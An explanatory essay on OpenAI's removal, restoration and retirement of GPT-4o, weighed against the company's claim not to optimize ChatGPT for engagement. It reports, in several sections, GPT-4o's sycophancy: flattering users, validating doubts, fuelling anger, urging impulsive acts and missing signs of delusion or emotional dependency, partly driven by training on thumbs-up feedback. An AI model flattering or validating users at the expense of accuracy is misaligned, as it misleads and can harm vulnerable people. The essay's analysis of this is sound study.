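# OpenAI's Restoration of GPT-4o and Its Claim Not to Optimize ChatGPT for Engagement

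## ChatGPT, GPT-4o and the ways to measure engagement

ChatGPT is a chatbot that the American company OpenAI released in late 2022. People write or speak to it, and a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce more text, composes the answers. OpenAI periodically replaces the model, and new models differ in tone as well as skill. On 4 August 2025, OpenAI wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it did not measure ChatGPT's success by the time people spent in it. Three days later it replaced GPT-4o, a model that many users found warm and validating, with GPT-5, which was cooler in tone. Users protested, and within a day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised paying subscribers that they would get GPT-4o back.

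OpenAI's restoration of GPT-4o, the model to which some users were most attached, may not contradict its statement that it doesn't try to hold people's attention, though it appears to. OpenAI had rejected one measure of engagement, how much and how often people use a product, but kept another, since it wrote in the same post that it watches whether users return. It may also have restored the model for reasons that had little to do with engagement.

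Six dates frame the episode:

- 13 May 2024: OpenAI launches GPT-4o.
- 25 April 2025: OpenAI finishes releasing an update that makes GPT-4o conspicuously flattering, and starts to undo it within days.
- 4 August 2025: OpenAI publishes its statement on what it optimizes ChatGPT for.
- 7 August 2025: GPT-5 replaces GPT-4o in ChatGPT (the removal).
- 12 August 2025: Altman announces that GPT-4o is back in the menu of models for all paying users (the restoration).
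- 13 February 2026: OpenAI withdraws GPT-4o from ChatGPT for the last time (the retirement).

### One name, several versions

OpenAI's *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024) introduced GPT‑4o (the "o" stands for "omni") as a model that accepts text, sound, images and video and can answer in text, sound or images. It brought new features to free users, as OpenAI's *Spring Update* (2024) advertised, and was ChatGPT's default model until August 2025. The dispute concerns the model that writes text. ChatGPT's voice and image features run on related but separate models, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, and remained available after the text model was retired.

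OpenAI used the name "GPT-4o" for a series of versions of the model. By May 2025 it had released five major updates under that name, all focused on personality and helpfulness, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). In its *Model Release Notes* for August 2024, OpenAI announced a version that people tended to prefer and admitted that it could not describe exactly how the answers differed. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) warned developers against building on the label that pointed to ChatGPT's current GPT-4o, because the model behind it tended to change without notice.

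After the April 2025 episode, OpenAI went back to the late March version of GPT-4o. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, includes that version among the updates that Altman called too sycophantic. The release notes record only one further change to GPT-4o before August, a fix to the instructions for generating images. The model that OpenAI removed and then restored in August was therefore probably close to the March version. Findings about the April version, which was available for only a few days, may not apply to the restored model.

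### What people paid for

In 2025 most people could use ChatGPT for free. Plus cost $20 a month and Pro $200. VentureBeat, a technology news site, also listed a Team plan at $30 and plans for large organizations and universities. Before the removal, GPT-4o was part of what subscribers paid for. *Comparison of ChatGPT Plans*, a guide from San Diego State University, shows Plus with higher limits on GPT-4o use than the free tier. In August 2025 OpenAI added a cheaper plan, Go, in India, and in 2026 it gave the American price as $8 in *Introducing ChatGPT Go, now available worldwide*. Developers paid separately to connect their own software to the models through the API, where GPT-4o stayed available throughout.

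ChatGPT carried no advertising in 2025. OpenAI did not announce that it would start testing ads until January 2026, in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026). A site funded by advertising can earn more from each extra minute of attention. A ChatGPT Plus subscriber, however, paid $20 a month regardless of how many messages she sent, and each answer used computing capacity that OpenAI had to provide. Altman gave the load on graphics chips as the reason for offering another model, GPT-4.5, only to Pro users. Consumer income therefore depended on how many free users began to pay and how long subscribers stayed. OpenAI itself said that people whom ChatGPT really helps will decide to subscribe for the long term.

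### Minutes, returns and users

Time spent is the total number of minutes people use a product. Someone who talks to ChatGPT for an hour and a half every evening adds 90 minutes a day to the total.

The return rate is the share of users who come back within a day, a week or a month. If 100 people use ChatGPT on Monday and 60 of them use it again on Tuesday, the daily return rate is 60 per cent.

Daily active users are the different people who use the product on a given day. A student who opens the app ten times on Tuesday counts once.

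The measures can move in opposite directions. Suppose that 100 people try a brisk chatbot on Monday, and 60 return on Tuesday for five minutes each. Another 100 try a talkative one, and 40 return for half an hour each. The brisk chatbot has the higher return rate, but the talkative one collects 1,200 minutes on Tuesday against 300. If 50 new people also use the talkative chatbot on Tuesday, it has 90 daily active users against 60, despite its lower return rate. A company can truthfully say that it does not try to increase minutes and still work hard to raise its return rate and daily active users. On the day of the August statement, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, celebrated the number of weekly users, 700 million, up from 500 million at the end of March, in a post that Willison (2025) reproduced.

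These figures can influence a model's character in two ways. One is the A/B test, in which a company gives randomly chosen users different versions and compares what they do. In April 2025, for example, users who received one candidate version of GPT-4o were more likely to come back daily than users who received other candidates, according to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. OpenAI chose that candidate for release.

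The other route is user-signal training, which trains a model on answers that users preferred, rated or came back for. The model writes several answers to a prompt, a scoring system rates them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If people click "thumbs up" more often when ChatGPT praises their business plans, and those clicks feed the score, the next version will praise business plans more often. OpenAI added a signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the April update, and later concluded in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had given short-term feedback too much weight.

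The routes need separate treatment because the evidence for them differs. In its account of the April update, OpenAI named clicks as a training signal. It listed "usage patterns" among the results of A/B tests, which come later, when the company decides whether to release a finished candidate. That account does not establish that OpenAI trained GPT-4o directly on return visits. Choosing between candidates by their return rates could still favour an agreeable model, though more slowly and without anyone having asked for one.

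### Sycophancy, validation and reliance

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them at the expense of accuracy or their interests. When a user jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the April version replied that the idea had potential. Flattery is the least harmful form of sycophancy, but OpenAI also found that the update had validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

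Emotional validation means telling people that their feelings or views are understandable and justified. "It makes sense that you were hurt when your sister forgot your birthday" is validation, and probably warranted. "She has never cared about you, so cut her off" is sycophantic because it goes beyond anything the model could know. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives a harder case, in which a frightened person believes that aircraft are stealing his thoughts. Its example of a good answer takes the fear seriously and tells him plainly that no aircraft can do this. Warmth alone is therefore not proof of sycophancy, and users who missed GPT-4o's warmth were not necessarily asking for flattery.

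Emotional reliance is attachment to a chatbot, or dependence on it, that displaces other relationships or harms well-being. For example, a man might stop seeing his friends because he would rather talk to ChatGPT. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 per cent of weekly users showed possible signs of heightened attachment. The New York Times reported 800 million weekly users, which would make that roughly 1.2 million people. OpenAI cautioned that such rare conversations are hard to count and that its estimate might change.

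People who spend long hours in ChatGPT may well be more likely to rely on it emotionally, but long hours alone do not establish reliance, since a programmer may use it all day without becoming attached to it. In research with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, OpenAI found that extended daily use was associated with worse outcomes for users. It is unclear from this correlation whether heavy use causes harm or unhappy people use chatbots more.

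### Why OpenAI might have brought the model back

Months later, when it announced GPT-4o's retirement, OpenAI (2026) explained that it had restored the model because some Plus and Pro users needed more time to move tasks such as creative brainstorming to another model, and because they preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth. If OpenAI wanted to respect users' choice and give them time to adapt, we would expect it to give a clear period of notice and bring back other models that people missed. It did bring back several, including o3 and o4-mini, which people used for step-by-step reasoning. But free users did not get GPT-4o back, though they had as much reason as paying users to want time to adapt. The exclusion suggests that choice was not the whole reason, although a shortage of chips might also explain it.

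The exclusion makes sense if OpenAI wanted to keep paying customers. A wave of cancellations after 7 August, or an internal forecast of one, would be strong evidence for this. Steady subscription numbers, with no sign that OpenAI was worried about them, would be evidence against it. Later reporting adds only a little evidence. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) described the loss of subscribers as a continuing challenge for the company, but it appeared months later, in April 2026, and did not connect the loss with GPT-4o.

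The launch of GPT-5 also had problems unrelated to users' feelings. VentureBeat reported that the mechanism for sending each question to a suitable model was broken. Willison (2025) pointed out the day after the launch, in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, that the old models had vanished with no transition period. If the restoration was a repair, OpenAI would be expected to bring back whatever worked quickly and remove it once GPT-5 ran properly. The speed of the restoration and the return of several models together fit this explanation. GPT-4o then remained for six months, which is long for a repair but reasonable for a transition.

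Finally, OpenAI may have been pursuing higher return rates in a way that favours models that validate their users. This explanation requires that validation makes people come back and that OpenAI acted on that fact. Experiments can test the first claim. Good evidence for the second would be an internal comparison showing that people with GPT-4o returned more often than similar people with GPT-5, along with evidence that a decision-maker relied on it. If people came back equally often to both models, or missed GPT-4o only because they were used to it, the explanation would be much weaker.

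Altman's promise that OpenAI would "watch usage to determine how long to support" GPT-4o is weak evidence that the company optimizes for engagement. He did not define usage, and any firm would look at it before spending money on an old product. OpenAI's later retirement of GPT-4o is evidence against the cruder idea that it would keep any model that drew people back. But by then, according to OpenAI, only 0.1 per cent of users chose GPT-4o on a given day, so losing it would hardly have changed ChatGPT's total usage.

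All four explanations can be true at once, as when a subscriber threatens to cancel because a clumsy launch has removed, without warning, the model she came back to every evening. Evidence can still show how much each reason mattered, such as whether OpenAI would have restored GPT-4o if nobody had threatened to leave, or if GPT-5 had worked on its first day. The reasons had to outweigh a drawback OpenAI already knew about. In its August statement, before the removal, the company had conceded that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognize signs of delusion or emotional dependency. It later reported that GPT-5 gave over 25 per cent fewer poor responses in mental health emergencies.

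### Three claims that people run together

Critics of the restoration often say that OpenAI maximizes time spent in ChatGPT. The company denies this, and did so again in January 2026 as it prepared to introduce advertising, according to an AFP report on SpaceDaily. Evidence that OpenAI set a target for minutes of use, or approved a release because it lengthened sessions, would disprove the denial. The restoration is not evidence of either. A subscriber on a flat fee who talks for four hours a day brings in no more revenue than one who asks a single question, and costs more to serve.

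A different claim is that OpenAI pursues return rates, which the company partly concedes. It says that it pays attention to whether people come back, because this shows that ChatGPT is useful. Hill and Valentino-DeVries go further, reporting that daily and weekly returns had become an important yardstick by April 2025. (They also report an October goal of 5 per cent more daily active users, but that is a separate measure, which newcomers can also raise.) This claim could be true without making the August statement false, but it would make the statement less reassuring, because people may return to a chatbot for its flattery as readily as for its help, and the return rate alone doesn't show which.

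A third claim is that commercial pressure affects which models stay available. This could be true even if OpenAI ignored both minutes and return rates, because it could keep a model just to avoid losing subscribers, including those who use ChatGPT for ten minutes a day. Commercial pressure can also favor retiring an old model, since each one takes up chips and staff. OpenAI defended retiring GPT-4o by saying it could then concentrate on the models most people use. The restoration is more relevant to this claim than to the other two, because OpenAI gave subscribers time to adapt but did not do the same for free users who had relied on the same model.

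## What OpenAI said ChatGPT is built to do

OpenAI published *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* three days before it removed GPT-4o and eight days before Altman announced the restoration. OpenAI described ChatGPT as a tool for making progress, learning something or solving a problem, after which people go back to their lives. Its examples were preparing for a difficult conversation with a boss, understanding lab results, and untangling one's thoughts when feeling stuck. Two of these are partly emotional, and OpenAI presented encouragement as part of the product, suggesting that ChatGPT might offer "a tailored pep talk" for the conversation with the boss.

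### What the August post rules out

OpenAI rejected time spent and clicks as measures of success. It said it cares "more about whether you leave the product having done what you came for", and that less time in ChatGPT is often a sign that it worked. For instance, if ChatGPT books a doctor's appointment by itself, the user does not need to be in the app at all.

The denial concerns only how OpenAI judges success, so OpenAI could still record how long people use ChatGPT. It must measure session length in some form, because the same post announced that ChatGPT would remind people to take a break during long sessions. The word "optimizing" appears only in the post's title. The post doesn't explain what OpenAI trains its models to maximize, or how it chooses between two candidate versions that do well on different measures.

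OpenAI also did not explain how it finds out whether people have done what they came for. Someone who wanted a spreadsheet formula will probably stop asking once it works, but someone who came to talk about a divorce has no such clear end point. Return visits are much easier to count, and OpenAI tracks whether users come back daily, weekly or monthly, "because that shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to". That inference is doubtful, since people may also come back for comfort, company or praise. OpenAI expected people whom ChatGPT helps to want more from it and subscribe.

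Press coverage made the denial broader. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI says they are no longer optimizing ChatGPT to keep you chatting* attributed to OpenAI's post a sentence disclaiming any attempt to maximize time spent, but the post does not contain that sentence. The headline also implies that OpenAI used to optimize for long conversations and had now stopped, though OpenAI did not admit to ever doing so.

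The break reminders are the most concrete measure in the post. A pop-up told users that they had been chatting for a while and asked whether this was a good time for a break. Its two buttons were "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful", so neither suited someone who wanted to stop because the conversation had been useless or upsetting. If OpenAI counted clicks on "This was helpful" as successes, it would count too many. The reminders come under the heading "On healthy use", but OpenAI did not define how much use is healthy, and the phrase "healthy engagement" does not occur in the post. OpenAI promised only to keep adjusting when and how the reminders appear.

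OpenAI said that GPT-4o had, in rare instances, missed signs of delusion or emotional dependency, which is the most awkward admission for the restoration. The company also mentioned the April update and said it was working on ways to measure long-term usefulness, not just whether people liked an answer at the time. More than 90 physicians in over 30 countries had helped it write criteria for judging long conversations. It set itself the test of whether its own staff would feel reassured if someone they loved turned to ChatGPT for support, and acknowledged that it was still working towards an unequivocal yes. Eight days later it was again offering paying customers the model it had criticized by name. That is compatible with what it wrote about time spent but harder to reconcile with the test, unless OpenAI believed that suddenly withdrawing the model would hurt attached users more than keeping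 it available.

### Three versions of one model

An invented example shows how much the August denial leaves open. Suppose that OpenAI tries three versions of a model, each on 1,000 users, and gets these results:

| Version | Users who return each day | Minutes per returning user | Total minutes per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 20 | 8,000 |
| B | 500 | 15 | 7,500 |
| C | 500 | 25 | 12,500 |

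If OpenAI chooses B over A, time spent falls by 500 minutes a day, or about 6 per cent, and the daily return rate rises from 40 to 50 per cent. That choice would be consistent with everything in the August post.

If A and C were the only candidates, OpenAI could choose C for its return rate without anyone looking at the minutes, and time spent would still rise by more than half. Growth in total minutes therefore can't show that the August statement was false, nor can a fall show that OpenAI has stopped caring whether people come back. Both questions depend on which column the decision-makers looked at, and internal accounts of usage targets are better evidence of that than public figures.

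The choice between B and C is more revealing. Both bring back the same number of people. If they are equally helpful, OpenAI has two reasons to prefer B: it has said that less time is often a sign of success, and B costs less to run. A record of choosing versions like C in such cases would be evidence against the August post.

### Altman on attachment

On 10 August, after promising to bring GPT-4o back but before it had returned for all paying users, Altman wrote a long post on X about people's attachment to particular models. He called it "different and stronger" than attachment to earlier technology, according to the extract in Daring Fireball's *OpenAI Brings Back Legacy ChatGPT 4o Model in Response to Outcry* (2025). He also called it a mistake to withdraw the old models suddenly, saying that users depended on them "in their workflows". He did not apologize for taking away a companion,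 although the attachment he described went well beyond work.

Altman added that OpenAI had been tracking this attachment closely for about a year, which would mean since around the summer of 2024, soon after GPT-4o's launch. If he was right, the company knew before the August protests that people grew attached to its models, though it may well have underestimated how strongly they would react.

Mint's *Sam Altman warns some ChatGPT users are using AI in ‘self-destructive ways’* (2025) quoted Altman's concern for users who are mentally fragile and prone to delusion. Digital Watch's *Altman warns of harmful AI use after model backlash* summarized his post as saying that using ChatGPT as a therapist or life coach did not trouble him in itself, because many people already benefit from it. He worried about advice that subtly undermines a user's long-term well-being. He proposed to "treat adult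 users like adults", which according to Geekflare's *Sam Altman Talks About AI as ‘Life Coach’* would sometimes include pushing back on them.

These worries create a problem for the reasoning in the August post. If advice can harm people subtly, they may not notice and may keep using ChatGPT. An attached user who opens the app every night raises the daily return rate whether the conversations help or isolate her. Altman seems to have seen the need for a better measure. At the end of his post, reproduced in Kellogg's *Bluesky Thread* (2025), he argued that OpenAI was better placed than earlier technology companies to know how its users were doing, because ChatGPT can ask them about their short-term and long-term goals.

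Altman returned to the subject in February 2026, a week before GPT-4o's retirement, on a live podcast whose host told him that thousands of messages about the model were arriving in the chat. Fortune (2026) quoted him as saying that relationships with chatbots were something "we got to worry about more" and no longer an abstract concept. By his own account, they had already been a concrete issue for OpenAI since 2024.

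### What the Model Spec covers

OpenAI also publishes rules for how its models should behave. The 27 October 2025 version of its *Model Spec* ranks these rules by authority. Neither users nor developers can override a "root" rule. A model can set aside a "guideline" when the context calls for it, for example by swearing when a user wants to hear a realistic pirate.

The October version has a root rule on companionship under the heading "Respect real-world ties". The model may not form a relationship with a user that undermines their capacity or desire for human relationships, and it may not increase emotional closeness on its own initiative. If a user writes that he is a little lonely tonight, the model should express sympathy and ask what would help, rather than say it wishes it could hold him and tell him how special he is. In another example, a user is thinking of dropping all his friends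 because they never understand him. The model should acknowledge his frustration and ask whether he has told them how he feels, without suggesting that he rely on the chatbot instead.

In an announcement reproduced in *AI Craziness Mitigation Efforts*, Jason Wolfe of OpenAI described this section as new and said it was meant to avoid patterns that could encourage isolation or emotional reliance. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* presented the change as making longstanding goals more explicit. The goals could be older than the section, but the explicit rule came more than two months after OpenAI restored GPT-4o.

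The rule allows warmth. Tone is a guideline, so a user can get a more affectionate style by asking for it, as long as the model doesn't encourage her to withdraw from other people. The Spec's rule on delusions similarly distinguishes acknowledging a feeling from confirming an ungrounded belief. In principle, then, OpenAI could have offered the people who missed GPT-4o much of its manner without the behaviour that worried the company. The Spec also says that in conversations about mental health the model should never change the subject or quit. That is sensible for someone in distress, but it leaves other parts of ChatGPT, such as the break reminders, to interrupt very long conversations.

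Under another root rule, "No other objectives", the model must not pursue revenue for OpenAI or try to sell upgrades. If a user who is short of money and mostly needs coding hints and help with emails asks whether to upgrade from the free plan, the model should tell her that the free plan may be enough. OpenAI's list of forbidden goals does not include time spent or return rates, though OpenAI introduced the list as incomplete.

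Even a longer list would not settle the question about GPT-4o, because the rule limits only what the model may aim for during a conversation. OpenAI can follow a different aim when it chooses between models. Version B in the table might never mention a subscription and might obey every rule in the Spec, and OpenAI could still release it because 500 people came back instead of 400. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) notes that the Spec describes the model, not the entire product. Letting subscribers choose last year's model from a menu was a decision about the product, so rules on how a model should answer don't determine it.

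Written rules also have limited effect when training works against them. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how well models follow their makers' published rules, gives the example of the April 2025 update, which made GPT-4o more sycophantic even though OpenAI's specification forbade sycophancy. In the October version of the specification, OpenAI acknowledges that the models in use do not yet fully reflect it. OpenAI did add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests that month, but the change applied to future releases, and GPT-4o, which was already in the model menu, stayed there until February.

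### From time spent to "non-beneficial" time

OpenAI repeated its denial in January 2026 when it announced that it would test advertising. Fidji Simo, the executive who signed the post, set out five principles. In one, OpenAI stated, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT", and promised to put users' trust and experience before revenue. In another, it said that advertisements do not influence ChatGPT's answers. During the test, OpenAI would also keep advertisements away from conversations about sensitive subjects such as mental health, so it would not earn advertising revenue directly from the conversations in which emotional reliance is most likely to develop.

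The January wording is firmer than the August wording. In August OpenAI described how it measures success, which left open the possibility that it measures one thing and optimizes for another. In January it denied optimizing for engagement. It did not mention return rates, so it neither repeated nor withdrew its earlier statement that it watches them. A 26 March update to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reported that the ads had no effect on measures of consumer trust and that few people dismissed the ads. It did not explain how OpenAI measures trust.

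In a post a day before that update, OpenAI explained its "No other objectives" rule as a commitment to optimize answers for users' benefit "and not revenue or non-beneficial time-on-site". This goes further than the October rule, which does not mention time. The commitment also describes what OpenAI intends when it trains its models, so it covers more than how a model behaves in a single conversation.

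The word "non-beneficial" weakens the commitment, though. OpenAI may have added it for a good reason, since a student who spends three hours on calculus with ChatGPT is using her time well. But OpenAI did not say who decides which time is beneficial, or how. A lonely man who talks to ChatGPT for 90 minutes every night may find the time well spent. His sister may disagree, and a psychologist might want to know whether he has stopped seeing his friends. Under the March wording, OpenAI could optimize for the time he spends if it judged that this did him good, which the January wording did not allow.

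The March post came after GPT-4o's retirement, so it is not evidence of what OpenAI was thinking when it restored the model. It does show that OpenAI's stated position has varied. The company first rejected time spent as a measure of success, then as something to optimize for, and then only where the time doesn't benefit users. Its clearest statement on return rates is still the August post, in which OpenAI treated them as good news.

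### When coming back is a sign of usefulness

OpenAI has a reasonable case for tracking whether users come back to ChatGPT, since people go back to a good doctor. A thumbs-up records how someone felt about an answer when it arrived, whereas someone who returns a month later has had time to find out whether the advice worked. If ChatGPT misreads a man's lab results and his doctor corrects the mistake, he will probably trust it less next time. Flattery can also reduce trust, for example when a business plan that ChatGPT praised fails to attract customers. Return rates also give OpenAI no reason to make answers longer than necessary. If OpenAI ignored return rates, it would have to rely more on ratings and surveys, and giving ratings too much weight was part of what went wrong in April.

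But people also return to what flatters them. Employees told the New York Times that users in OpenAI's own tests came back more often to the candidate that became the April update, which, if true, was a sign of this. A useful answer can even lower the return rate. If a woman has quarrelled with her sister and ChatGPT suggests that she call her, the two may make up, and then she has no reason to come back about it. If ChatGPT instead tells her every evening that she is right and her sister is cruel, the quarrel continues and she keeps coming back. Waiting a month to measure would not help, because the damage is slow and she may never connect it with ChatGPT.

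Return rates are therefore strong evidence of usefulness when users soon find out that an answer was bad, as with computer code or a tax form. They are much weaker evidence for conversations about loneliness, love or self-worth, where the user may be the only judge and the chatbot has influenced her judgement. People are also most likely to grow attached to a model in those conversations. OpenAI is probably right that returning shows usefulness for much of what people do with ChatGPT, but it is too confident about the uses that made GPT-4o hard to remove.

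OpenAI could test the claim with the same kind of randomized comparison it already uses before a release. To find out why people prefer version B, it could build a copy of B that is just as capable and kind but no longer gives unwarranted praise or agreement. If the number of users who return each day falls from 500 to 400 out of 1,000, flattery explains all of B's advantage over A, and if it stays at 500, flattery explains none of it.

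It takes longer to find out whether the extra visits help people. OpenAI could ask everyone in both groups, three months later, whether the advice they took had turned out well. If 600 of the 1,000 people with version A say yes and 700 do with version B, the higher return rate probably reflects better help. If 600 or fewer do with B, people are coming back more often without getting more out of it. OpenAI should separate the results by subject, since a large gain in coding could hide a loss among people who talk to ChatGPT about their marriages.

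Users' reports are not enough to judge emotional conversations. Someone ChatGPT has persuaded to cut off her family may say the advice turned out well. OpenAI would also need to know whether people see their friends more or less, whether they feel lonelier, and whether they have tried to use ChatGPT less and failed. Altman's idea of letting ChatGPT ask users how they are doing would cost little and reach many people, but it is the least reliable way to judge these conversations. Fondness for the model may lead a user both to come back and to give it a good report.

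## How GPT-4o was removed, restored and retired

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025 and again in February 2026. Users protested both times, but the company restored the model only after the first withdrawal. Its decisions between the two withdrawals are better evidence of why it restored the model than the explanation it gave afterwards.

### The launch of GPT-5

When a ChatGPT account received GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it lost eight older models at once. According to the release notes that Willison quoted the next day, these were GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.5, o3, o3-pro, o4-mini and o4-mini-high. Old conversations remained, but ChatGPT answered new messages in them with the nearest GPT-5 equivalent.

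OpenAI wanted to make ChatGPT simpler. Users had been choosing from a menu of models with names like "4o" and "o3", and Willison thought that many had stayed with the default and missed a year of progress. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI restores GPT-4o access in ChatGPT after user complaints* (2025) explained that GPT-5 came with a router that chose between a fast model and a slower one that reasons at length. Windows Central's *OpenAI pulling GPT-4o from ChatGPT felt like a free hit* quoted an OpenAI executive who defended the change by saying that people come for "a product, not a set of models".

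This motive had nothing to do with GPT-4o's conversational style, since OpenAI also removed the reasoning model o3 that day. OpenAI had criticized GPT-4o three days earlier for missing signs of delusion and dependency, but the removal is poor evidence that the company was acting on that criticism.

Altman admitted on 8 August that the router had been out of action for "a chunk of the day" and that GPT-5 had "seemed way dumber" as a result (post reproduced in Willison, 2025). Many people therefore first compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o while the router was broken. That could explain complaints about stupid answers, but it explains complaints about coldness less well, because a working router would still have sent people to GPT-5 models.

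### From protest to restoration

On 8 August, Altman took questions on Reddit. One user wrote that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend", and Altman replied that OpenAI was "working on something now", according to TechRadar's *'We hear you'*. Shortly before noon California time, he promised to bring GPT-4o back for Plus users and to base how long it stayed on usage.

Altman repeated the promise on X that day, along with other fixes to the launch. OpenAI would double Plus users' GPT-5 limits, adjust the router, show people which model was answering and make it easier to ask for longer reasoning. He applied the usage condition to "legacy models" in general, not just GPT-4o. He also wrote that traffic from developers had about doubled in 24 hours, so OpenAI was short of spare capacity when it agreed to run another model.

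Ticong (2025), in *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*, reported on 11 August that several people in the Reddit discussion had said they were cancelling their subscriptions. She gave no total and did not establish that the cancellations changed Altman's mind. Altman conceded that OpenAI had underestimated how much people valued certain traits of GPT-4o, but maintained that GPT-5 was better in most respects. By then, subscribers could restore GPT-4o by turning on a "show legacy models" setting.

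On 12 August OpenAI dropped that step and put GPT-4o in the menu of every paying user by default. Another setting brought back o3 and GPT-4.1. Altman promised "plenty of notice" if OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o again. VentureBeat reported that he also planned a warmer personality for GPT-5, less polarizing than GPT-4o's, and was exploring settings that would let each user choose a tone. OpenAI was already working to replace what people missed about GPT-4o, so it probably did not mean to keep the model forever.

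OpenAI announced no new safeguard with the restoration. In his posts of 8 and 12 August, Altman did not mention an age check or a limit on long conversations, or warn about the weaknesses OpenAI had described on 4 August. The break reminders that OpenAI had already announced applied to ChatGPT as a whole.

Restoring the model could have protected some people. Casey Fiesler, a professor whom Willison cited, agreed that ChatGPT should be more careful with personal advice, but pointed out that suddenly taking it away could hurt someone who already relied on it. This is a good argument for a gradual withdrawal, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI added no warning.

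The way OpenAI removed and restored GPT-4o looks much more like improvisation than a plan to sell the model back to free users. Such a plan would hardly have required OpenAI to take it from paying users too, or to announce its return bit by bit over five days. Free users did have GPT-4o until 7 August and then had to subscribe to get it back, and a Windows Central headline compared the episode to a free dose followed by a $20 paywall.

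### Sensitive conversations go to other models

In late September, users who had selected GPT-4o noticed that another model sometimes answered them. In a statement that Willison (2025) copied on 28 September, Turley said that OpenAI was testing a safety routing system. When a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics", ChatGPT might switch temporarily to GPT-5 or a reasoning model.

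The system chose a model for each message separately. A subscriber could select GPT-4o, ask for a soup recipe and get an answer from GPT-4o. If she then wrote that she had not been able to cook since her mother died, GPT-5 might reply instead. GPT-4o might answer again when she returned to the recipe. ChatGPT told her which model was active only if she asked.

OpenAI had first described this kind of routing as a measure for "acute distress", but The Decoder noted that Turley's wording covered far more. Grief, for example, is an emotional topic but usually not an emergency. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* reported that subscribers could not switch the routing off and quoted one who called the model menu "basically UI theater".

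On 3 October OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant, the fast version of GPT-5, to recognize distress better. According to OpenAI's release notes, when a user had selected a non-reasoning model, ChatGPT would now send conversations with signs of acute distress to GPT-5 Instant. The change applied to GPT-4o, which was a non-reasoning model.

The routing partly undid the restoration for people attached to GPT-4o. They could still choose the model, but another might answer when they wrote about the things that had made them attached to it. If OpenAI had restored GPT-4o mainly because emotional validation brings people back, it would have had the least reason to interfere with these conversations. The routing also annoyed the paying customers OpenAI had just placated.

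The routing is therefore evidence that, by late September, OpenAI was willing to put safety before the wishes of some subscribers. It is weaker evidence about OpenAI's priorities in August, because the company introduced the routing almost seven weeks after it restored GPT-4o, and families had begun to sue it in the meantime. OpenAI could have given little thought to risk on 8 August and changed its mind afterwards.

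### Altman's October posts and the adult-content plan

On 14 October, Altman promised to relax ChatGPT's restrictions in most cases, writing that OpenAI had managed to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could now do so safely. In the same post, quoted in Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT boss claims to have now 'mitigated' mental health issues with AI*, he said a new version of ChatGPT would arrive within weeks, with a personality closer to "what people liked about 4o". It would sound human or use many emoji if users wanted.

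Altman also announced that verified adults would have access to erotica from about December. He presented this as part of treating adults like adults, the principle he had cited in August when writing about attachment to GPT-4o. Axios' *OpenAI says yes to "erotica" for adult users* (2025) noted that the change could help OpenAI sell subscriptions and came while American lawmakers were considering tighter limits on companion chatbots.

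OpenAI did not release the feature in December. In January, it wrote that it was still making progress towards a version for adults and had introduced age prediction, a system for recognizing users under 18, in most markets. In March 2026, after two delays, it put the plan on hold indefinitely. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) attributed the decision to opposition from all three groups, citing Financial Times reporting.

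OpenAI said it wanted to study the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026). The technology site TechSpot reported that the company also cited its focus on other products, the reason it had just given for closing its video app, Sora.

Commercial pressure does not explain the outcome in any simple way. OpenAI gave up a feature that would probably have sold subscriptions, and it named emotional attachment among its concerns. But investors were among those who objected, so dropping the plan may also have seemed commercially sensible.

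Altman discussed GPT-4o again in a livestream on 28 October 2025 (the date is from OpenAI's list of its broadcasts). According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI live blog*, he called the model unhealthy for minors but said there were no current plans to withdraw it, because OpenAI wanted people to have the models they preferred. This was weaker than a promise to keep GPT-4o for paying adults, since OpenAI could change its plans at any time. The blog is also an unreliable guide to his exact words, since it calls the model "ChatGPT-4.0" and reports that Mira Murati appeared on stage as OpenAI's chief technology officer, a year after she had left the company.

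Altman conceded more in his warning about minors than in his remark about plans, because OpenAI had restored GPT-4o for anyone with a paid account. A subscription does not prove that the subscriber is an adult.

### Warmer successors

On 18 November, three weeks after the livestream, OpenAI notified developers that it would remove "chatgpt-4o-latest", the version of GPT-4o used in ChatGPT, from the API on 17 February 2026. The notice, which went only to developers, was the first formal sign that OpenAI was phasing out GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Deprecations* names a GPT-5.1 chat model as the replacement. VentureBeat noted at the time that the notice raised the question of how long GPT-4o would remain in consumer products.

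GPT-5.1, whose API version is dated 13 November, was the first of the warmer models Altman had promised. Neowin's *OpenAI to retire legacy GPT AI models on ChatGPT despite expecting backlash* describes it as warmer and friendlier than GPT-5, and concludes that OpenAI then no longer needed GPT-4o for its personality. OpenAI wrote that feedback from GPT-4o's users had directly shaped GPT-5.1 and its successor, GPT-5.2. Users could choose a basic style such as "Friendly" and separately adjust warmth, enthusiasm and emoji use.

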